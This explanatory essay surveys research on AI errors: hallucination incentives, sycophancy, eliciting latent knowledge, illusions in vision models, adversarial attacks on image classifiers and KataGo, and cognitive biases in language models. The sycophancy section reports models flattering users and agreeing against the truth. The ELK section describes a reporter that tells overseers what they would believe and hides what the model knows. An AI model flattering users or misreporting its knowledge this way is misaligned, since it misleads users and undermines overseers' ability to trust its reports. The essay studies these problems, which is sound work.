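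So a system can't always be accurate in both senses at once. Kalai and Vempala infer that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text well. Later training usually makes models more truthful but somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that training and noticeably less so afterwards. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which deliberately making models less calibrated led them to concentrate on facts they had learned well and make fewer false statements.

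Yet later training hasn't stopped models from guessing, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each can answer 70 correctly without guessing. One leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets 6 right by chance, and scores 76. Developers who choose the model with the higher score will choose the second, even though it also made 24 false statements.

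They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than t. With a target of 75%, each mistake loses three points. The cautious model still scores 70, but the guesser's score falls to 76 − 72 = 4.

OpenAI found this pattern in its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, o4-mini looked more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model, but it guessed much more often and was wrong 75% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their argument in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes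 an earlier attempt to have a model follow a stated confidence target, in which the model did not change its behavior when the target changed, and proposes a training method meant to fix this.

A model can also look up what it doesn't know. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* covers HalluHard, a test of 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Companies have released stronger models since, so these rates are out of date, but when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't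 know" still rewards guessing.

### Training on human approval

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it on human approval, which is only a proxy for correctness. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they think is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

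Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, is the best-known result. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the evidence. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons of answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected, and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that some models went along with illogical medical requests, in the worst case 100% of the time. Another group found that models would endorse either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started flattering users so much that it became unreliable.

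A slight lean in people's choices can become a strong one in the trained model. Many developers reward a high score but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the strength of that penalty. With ideal training,

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and that people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model turns that preference into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β, the weight on staying close to the original model, is 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, matching people's preference. If β is 0.1, it agrees 98% of the time. More computing power could make this worse by bringing the model closer to what the target rewards.

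According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies had found that sycophancy grew during this kind of training but had not fully explained how people's comparisons caused it. The paper offers an explanation along these lines and proposes a change to training that prevents any increase in agreement and otherwise alters the model as little as possible. Sycophancy is still common, however. In the retest that UA.News describes, nearly half of the 50 quirks had mostly disappeared from newer models, but approval of users' preferences was one of three that had become stronger.

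### Reporting what a model has learned

Even if developers removed all flattery and rewarded only answers that careful people judged correct, a model could still learn to report what those people would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, calls the task of extracting what else the model has learned "eliciting latent knowledge". *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

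Its main example is a vault with a diamond inside. One part of an AI system, the predictor, learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can work out the answer themselves.

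Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor has represented about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor may well have modelled the theft, since it had to predict that the picture on the camera would stop changing. The direct translator would then report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

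As with the two lights, the data fit both possibilities. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the direct translator and the human simulator match the training answers equally well if the people who write them never make a mistake, but the human simulator matches them better if those people are sometimes fooled. Mistakes in the training answers therefore favor the wrong one.

A preference for simple or fast reporters might not help either, because imitating a person could be easier than translating the predictor's internal activity. Some entrants in a contest for solutions suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator ignores everything that doesn't affect the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source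 of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, then answer according to that story. Its answers would change with the predictor's state without containing anything the predictor had learned about the diamond.

The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample shows that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Ordinary precautions also help in many cases. A scale under the diamond would reveal the theft that the photograph hides, and people could then give the right answer in training. But someone could tamper with the scale too, and the center wants a method that works when people have no instrument left to check. Another approach is to look for the information inside the model instead of asking the model for it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's internal activity helps predict whether its statements are accurate, even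 when the statements show no sign of doubt.

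## Experiments on machine vision and game playing

Experimenters can find out which mistakes real machines make by giving people and machines the same picture or game position, one with a known right answer. Proofs about learning can't show this. Human vision also makes systematic mistakes, and an ideal observer would make some of them too.

### Illusions as good guesses

A thin diamond shape drifting sideways seems to move sideways when it stands out clearly from its background, but diagonally when it is faint. A fatter diamond seems to move almost exactly sideways in both cases. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explain both facts by assuming that measurements at the eye are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones.

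Vision needs some assumption because a straight edge seen through a small hole reveals only its movement at right angles to itself, not any sliding along its length. The brain's first measurements of motion each cover only a small patch of the scene, so it has to combine measurements of edges that point in different directions to work out how a whole shape is moving.

For a single speed, the best estimate under these assumptions is

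estimate = measured speed × p² / (p² + s²)

where s² is the variance of the measurement noise and p² is the variance of the speeds that the observer expects, centred on zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer measures a car's speed as 10 metres a second and that p² is 90. On a clear day s² is 10, and the estimate is 9. In fog s² rises to 90, and the estimate drops to 5. Experiments have found that low-contrast patterns do look slower to people, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

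The same reasoning applies to the diamonds. The edges of a thin diamond point in nearly the same direction, so they provide nearly the same information about its movement. The preference for slowness then selects the slowest movement that roughly fits those edges, which is diagonal. In a clear picture, the small differences between the edges are enough to correct the mistake.

Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint moving diamonds, from thin to fat. The direction people saw them move changed gradually across the series, and the model fitted this change closely. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of expected speeds. The researchers set it by hand for each experiment, but varying it a hundredfold didn't change the pattern, and no setting would make thin diamonds easier to judge than fat ones.

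They admit that they had no direct evidence for the exact prior. Geisler and Kersten's commentary, *Illusions, perception and Bayes* (2002), recommends measuring how fast things move in natural scenes. The simplest version of the model also gets some quantities wrong. For example, it predicts that the total contrast of two patterns affects their apparent relative speed, but for people only the ratio of the contrasts mattered much. *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2005) later refined the model to account for how answers vary from trial to trial.

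A machine with a better camera could rely less on the preference for slowness. If the noise variance in the example above were 1, the estimate would be 9.9. But at night or in heavy rain, noisy images would give the machine the same problem humans have.

### Texture, shape and patterns that people miss

Machines can also use different evidence from people to reach the same answers. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a study of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made pictures in which the shape and the texture belonged to different things, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the figure was 22%.

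A rule based on texture and a rule based on shape mostly give the same answer on ordinary photographs, so the labels didn't determine which one the classifier learned. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of many paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time and was also more robust to many kinds of distortion, such as added noise.

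In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Google researchers reported a later model that classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, much closer to the human rate. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Gavrikov and colleagues studied models that take images and text and answer in text. Changing only the wording of the request moved the share of shape answers between 49% and 72%. Texture bias therefore resulted from particular training methods and isn't a fixed property of machine vision.

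Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system fail, have been harder to get rid of. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a dog "cat" after changes too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors are not meaningless glitches, as many researchers had thought.

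"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers added faint patterns to each photograph so that a trained classifier would assign it to a randomly chosen category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong, because a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog. But a new classifier trained only on this set labelled 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint patterns must therefore have contained real information about the categories. The classifier was using evidence that people miss, if evidence means anything that helps predict the labels.

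Other researchers disputed how far this goes. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled a classifier but taught a new one nothing useful, so at least some of them are plain errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) found that the patterns were much less useful to systems that learned from images without labels. This suggests that many of the patterns are shortcuts to the labels and carry little information about cats and dogs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) found that people aren't completely blind to the patterns either. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people made choices that matched the alterations slightly more often than chance.

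Engineers can make classifiers more resistant to such attacks by training them on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that reached 74% accuracy against a standard attack on the same ten categories. They estimated that people would get only about 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

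### Familiar things with one change

Vision-language models have a different source of error because they were trained on a great deal of text about what the world usually contains. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

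All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the usual version. They did worst on animals with an extra leg and on game boards with a row or column added or removed (2% on each), and better on chessboards with a missing or replaced piece (26%). People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

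A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language part to use. The encoders in these models were mostly good enough. Vo and colleagues trained a simple program to read the number of legs from the encoders' output, and it was right 95% of the time. Removing the background from the pictures raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, probably because the familiar subject was harder to recognise. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points.

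Bayes' rule makes the models' answers look more reasonable. Suppose one chicken picture in a million shows three legs, and a system's leg count is right 95% of the time. If the system counts three legs, the odds that the chicken has three are 19 × 1/1,000,000, or about one in 53,000, so two is still by far the better guess. A person who looks carefully at a clear picture has much stronger evidence than this and can trust it over the prior. Someone who asks a machine to count wants to know about that particular picture, and a machine that reports the usual number will miss the cases inspection is meant to catch, such as a part with a missing bolt.

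Knowledge of the world can't explain all the errors, though. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern except in one cell. The models couldn't have learned about these grids in training, but they counted the marks in the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their mistakes followed the pattern of the neighbouring cells.

Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little. As the models reasoned for longer, their accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell. o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with a program, but did so for only 30% of the questions. Models that developers had trained to count did better, with 36% accuracy. The same problem made the test pictures difficult to create. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw an Audi with five rings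 in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

### Seeing an illusion or remembering it

Optical illusions provide a sharper test, because many famous ones appear on the internet with their answers. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model that replies "they are the same size" may have compared the circles, or recognised the figure and remembered the answer. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by making one of the two circles actually larger.

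Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, tested genuine and fake versions of 14 illusions, asking both how each figure is and how it appears. On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. On the fake versions of the illusions it had got right, it answered both correctly only 14% of the time, while people got every one right. Its usual mistake was to say that two visibly different circles were really equal. Claude 3.5 got none of the fake versions completely right and did almost as badly when the surrounding circles were removed, so memory of famous figures may not explain all of its errors.

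*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 27 illusions and 15 models. The researchers altered each illusion by ten different amounts so that the right answer changed, and made matching control pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and counted a model as correct only if it got both right. The last column of the table shows the fall in accuracy on illusions divided by the fall on controls.

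| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic control | Altered control | Ratio of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48% across the classic and altered illusions, but GPT-5 nearly always gave the textbook answer, whereas Haiku did about equally well on both versions. GPT-5's accuracy fell about twice as much on illusions as on controls, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the model relying on memory over the picture. They suspect that the small Qwen model's vision was too weak.

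On illusions of size, telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered pictures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. So once the instruction discouraged the textbook answer, the model could often detect real differences, but it also reported ones that weren't there. Accuracy usually fell as the alterations grew stronger, even on controls. Memory alone doesn't explain this, because larger differences should be easier to see.

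Newer models have improved on at least some of this. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer in fewer than 1% of cases and Haiku in 3% or 13%, depending on whether it could reason before answering. On drawings without the misleading elements, Sonnet detected real differences of 10% almost every time.

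This doesn't yet show that the newer models see through illusions. In every drawing that contained an illusion, the physically correct answer was the textbook one, for example that the lines are equal, so a model could have scored well from memory. Real differences appeared only in drawings without the misleading elements, so the experiment didn't test the two together, which is where GPT-5 had failed.

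When asked how the picture looks, the models gave illusory answers again. These made up between 71% and 89% of answers even after the question had stated the truth. Watanabe also reversed the misleading elements, so that the other line should look longer to a person. In 85% of the cases where Sonnet could reason first and named a side, it chose the side that the illusion favours. This suggests that its answers depended on the drawing as well as the name of the figure. For five illusions, though, the models often gave the illusory answer even when nothing in the drawing should cause it. For instance, they reported a triangle in a Kanizsa figure after Watanabe had turned its corners outwards so that people should not see one.

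Reporting how a picture looks to people isn't necessarily an error. A person who asks which line looks longer may want that answer, and a designer could use it to predict how customers will see a logo. The experiment also had no human participants, so Watanabe relied on earlier research for the direction in which each illusion skews human perception.

### Where the errors come from

A wrong answer about a picture may be *recalled*, if the model repeats what people have written about a familiar figure. It may be *inherited*, if the model has absorbed a human tendency and applies it to pictures that nobody has described. It may also be *machine-specific*, if people wouldn't give it. Engineers need to know which kind of error it is, because training a model on altered versions of famous illusions could stop it from giving recalled answers but might not remove an inherited tendency.

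Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, argue that most errors models make on classic illusions come from unbalanced training data. Nearly every illusion on the internet is genuine, so models are rarely trained on pictures that look like illusions but aren't. Without tools, the Gemini models they tested did almost perfectly on genuine illusions and well below chance on altered ones. When given simple drawing tools, the models often used them well and then ignored the result. Asked whether a line was straight, a model would draw a perfectly straight line beside it, show the original clearly curving away, and still answer that the original was straight.

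Wang and Wang doubt that models inherit human illusions, because the errors went in only one direction and because a model processes images so differently from the human eye. They also found an error specific to machines. Compressing an image file slightly changes the colours near edges, and the models sometimes reported these changes as real boundaries. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, count sensitivity to tiny pixel changes among the illusions that only machines have.

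The best evidence that models inherit human biases comes from an unfamiliar figure. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a drawing with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot. The 131 participants' average choice fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six people chose correctly. Five vision-language models also chose too low, with average positions from 4.3 to 8.0, and were right in only two of 299 trials. In a separate check, four models failed to name the illusion in all 80 attempts, so they probably weren't repeating an explanation they had read.

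Watanabe and colleagues then examined the inner workings of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose internal numbers are public. A simple program could read the slope of the line from the vision encoder's output with an average error of about two degrees, and work out the correct dot to within one dot. The model's own answers were off by four to six dots. The researchers also estimated which number the model was about to give at each of the language part's 64 layers. The right answer, "1", was the leading candidate around layers 35 to 45, but later layers replaced it with numbers around 5. Naming the illusion or asking the model to ignore prior knowledge barely changed its answer. Only telling the model the correct answer brought its response close to the truth.

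These results are good evidence that a model can have accurate information about a picture and still misreport it, but weaker evidence that it inherited the mistake from people. The correct dot was at the end of the column, so every possible error was in the same direction, and random picks would average the sixth dot from the top. The early lead of "1" could also reflect a general preference for that digit. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with the correct dot in the middle, which would show whether people and models still err the same way.

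If a machine makes the same perceptual errors as people, that doesn't prove it inherited them from people. Yang and colleagues describe image classifiers that learned only to recognise objects in photographs but still responded to some illusions of brightness and size much as people do. They argue that brains and machines both have to extract useful information from limited input, and may find similar shortcuts. This fits Weiss and colleagues' account of motion illusions, in which the error comes from the problem the visual system has to solve.

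### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did in chess, is much stronger than the best human players. If learning without human examples were enough to make judgement accurate, KataGo should have few weaknesses that a human could notice.

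Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. Their first successful version won through a technicality about when a game ends and how to score it, and critics objected that these wins were weak evidence about playing strength. A later version didn't rely on the technicality and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Letting KataGo examine many more positions before each move reduced its losses but didn't eliminate them.

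The second program plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounding the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo rates its win as nearly certain until the whole ring is about to be captured and can no longer be saved. A human player of moderate strength would notice the danger and respond. One likely explanation is that KataGo's network evaluates whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, and that this method fails when the stones form a loop. KataGo rarely met such loops in training because it played against a copy of itself, which gained nothing by creating them.

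People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program in early 2023. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs that were trained separately, so the weakness wasn't limited to one set of training games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already added positions with circular groups to its training, which helped against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated program in 91% of games. The researchers then trained KataGo and its attackers against each other over several rounds, but another new attacker won 81% of games against the resulting program. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, and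 an attacker beat it in 78% of games. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the circular group. As of that study, no known defence withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

The comparison with people is slightly unfair because the attackers could play a fixed program as often as they liked. No one could play a human champion that often, and the champion would learn from the first few losses. People might also have blind spots that a patient enough opponent could find. But KataGo learned without human games that could have biased it, and it still misjudged positions that an amateur can read correctly.

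## Experiments on the judgement of language models

Unlike KataGo, language models learn from an enormous amount of human material, so they could pick up human habits of judgement. They could also make errors that people don't. Researchers test for both by giving models experiments that psychologists designed for people.

### Adapting a human experiment

People who consider a high number before they estimate something usually give higher estimates than people who consider a low one, even if the number tells them nothing. Psychologists call this anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted the experiment for language models. They would ask, for example, whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then ask how many there are. They put each question to a model 100 times with a high number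 and 100 times with a low one, and measured the shift with a formula from human studies:

anchoring index = |median answer after high number − median answer after low number| / |high number − low number|

In an invented example, a model's median estimate is 1,700 fjords when it is first shown the number 2,500 and 900 when it is first shown 500. The index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the numbers shown, which is 800/2,000, or 0.4. A model that ignored the numbers would score 0, and one that repeated them would score 1. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

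A number in a question can be relevant, though. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably doesn't think it has ten. Huang and colleagues therefore also used unconnected numbers, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican, and these had less effect. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presents the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A good judge who doesn't know the answer should move towards the number only when it comes from the reliable source.

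Many of these experiments are in textbooks, so a model may remember the answer, as it may with famous illusions. In the best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. So that models could not rely on having read about Linda, Jhang wrote new characters, including a birdwatcher called Tomasz who may or may not drive a truck. Models can do better than people on this kind of problem. In a 2026 study that Jhang cites, GPT-5 made the error in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

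Small changes of wording can also alter the result. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models gave different moral judgements when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the morals of language models were untenable. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models picked the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. An experimenter who always listed the unbiased answer first could easily mistake this tendency for good judgement.

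A model may answer the same question differently each time, so experimenters have to ask it repeatedly. But repetition can't make up for a small number of questions. If a test of anchoring has five questions and they happen to be unusual, 10,000 more answers to them will only measure the same unusual result more precisely.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute human biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which careful thought can correct. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, might therefore be less biased than other models, especially when they reason for longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

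The questions came from a much larger collection by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which has 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. Kraishan picked five management scenarios for each of six biases. Besides anchoring and availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind), these were:

- framing, in which a choice depends on whether the same facts appear as gains or losses;
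- loss aversion, which gives losses more weight than equal gains;
- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a plan because of what it has already cost;
- confirmation bias, which favours evidence for what one already believes.

Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with something added to trigger the bias, and the model answered by choosing from a numbered scale. Kraishan allowed the reasoning models up to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and repeated each question ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls. The score for each scenario was

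score = ± (average option with trigger − average option without) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. If the trigger moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.16.

| Bias | Average score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven models |
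| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction in all seven, and reliable across scenarios |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite direction in all seven, but scenarios varied widely |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Opposite direction in all seven, but not reliable across scenarios |
| Escalation | −0.070 | Opposite direction in all seven, but not reliable across scenarios |
| Availability | −0.035 | No consistent effect |

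Anchoring was the only bias that the models shared with people. Reasoning models had no reliable advantage over the others. Ignoring direction, their shifts were 0.031 larger on average, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.010 smaller to 0.074 larger, so reasoning probably helped little in these scenarios. In the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, the average shift was between 0.24 and 0.30.

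Kraishan also measured how much the models reasoned, which often depended little on the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 used between 437 and 620 tokens on average when free to reason, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Within these amounts, more reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. The experiment did not test much longer reasoning, and today's leading models are more capable than these seven.

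The reversed biases are harder to interpret. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models so heavily to give rational answers that the models now overcorrect. On the loss-aversion questions, the models' answers resemble those of someone who cares only about the average payoff. But if the models were choosing by average payoff, the score counts some sensible choices as bias, which makes the comparison between reasoning models and others less informative.

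When Kraishan told the models to restate every number before they answered, anchoring fell in all five scenarios. The average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and five scenarios were too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057).

### Studies that found less anchoring

Other researchers have found less bias in larger models or reasoning models. In the experiment that included the fjords, Huang and colleagues measured an average index of 0.475 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.340 for the larger GPT-4o and 0.278 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami, Huang and colleagues had models haggle over second-hand goods and found that a high opening price affected the reasoning models o1 and QwQ less. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues tested eight biases. According to Kraishan's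 summary, two reasoning models resisted framing better but had no similar advantage on the other biases.

Some results for stronger models are unfavourable. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used 62 everyday questions about weather, share prices, flight times and the like, with hints that were factual, came from supposed experts or were irrelevant. Jhang reports that stronger GPT models in this study remained anchored even when told to ignore the hints or to reason step by step.

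Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini differ in size, training and knowledge, as well as in whether they reason. A model that knows roughly how many fjords Norway has will be harder to mislead, with or without reasoning. Kraishan turned reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 and changed nothing else about the model, which better isolates the effect of reasoning. In Kraishan's scenarios, the model also had to make choices, such as how much of a budget to allocate, that often have no correct answer to work out or remember. Reasoning might help more with questions that have a correct answer.

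### Where the biases come from

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Earlier research had found stronger biases after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seemed the likely cause.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a crossed design to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random settings, which produced twelve models. An OLMo model trained on Flan should resemble a T5 model trained on Flan if the instructions cause the biases, or an OLMo model trained on Tulu-2 if pretraining causes them.

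They measured 32 biases in each model and treated the 32 scores as coordinates, so that models with similar biases would be close together.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instructions | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with the same pretraining had the most similar biases, and the random settings made only a modest difference. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But the groups overlap a good deal, so we can only partly predict a system's biases from the pretrained model it started from.

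Fine-tuning still mattered, because it brought out biases that were barely visible before. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, both pretrained models scored close to zero, but after the original developers' fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most T5 models stayed positive and most OLMo models stayed negative.

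The experiment doesn't establish that the biases come from human writing. OLMo and T5 have different internal designs and learned from different text, and either difference could explain why their biases differ.

### Where models differ from people

Some biases are stronger in models than in people, and others don't appear in people at all. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' advice on 22 realistic dilemmas with the answers of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do more good. A second study with 490 people confirmed this.

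In that study, Cheung and colleagues also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people didn't share. Those models' advice therefore depended on how the question was phrased. If one person asks whether to report a friend's tax fraud and another asks whether to keep quiet about it, a model that answers "no" to both gives them opposite advice.

According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues suggest that companies may have introduced this habit when they fine-tuned the models to behave like good chatbots. This is compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' evidence that pretraining shapes most biases, since they mainly tested biases known from human psychology.

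The largest differences between models and people appear in a study of faces. People judge strangers' characters from their faces, although research has found that these judgements have little or no basis in reality. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models pairs of computer-generated faces that differed in features people associate with competence or trustworthiness. GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face as the more competent one in 88% of trials, while Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier ratings that people would do so about 63% of the time.

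| Model | Judging competence | Choosing whom to hire, fund or trust with savings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

GPT-4o also relied on faces when asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster. It chose the less trustworthy-looking person 69% of the time. Even with photographs of rhesus monkeys, it chose the one people had rated as nicer as the more trustworthy 66% of the time. Its training data is unlikely to have included judgements about those monkeys, so it had probably learned something general about which features people trust.

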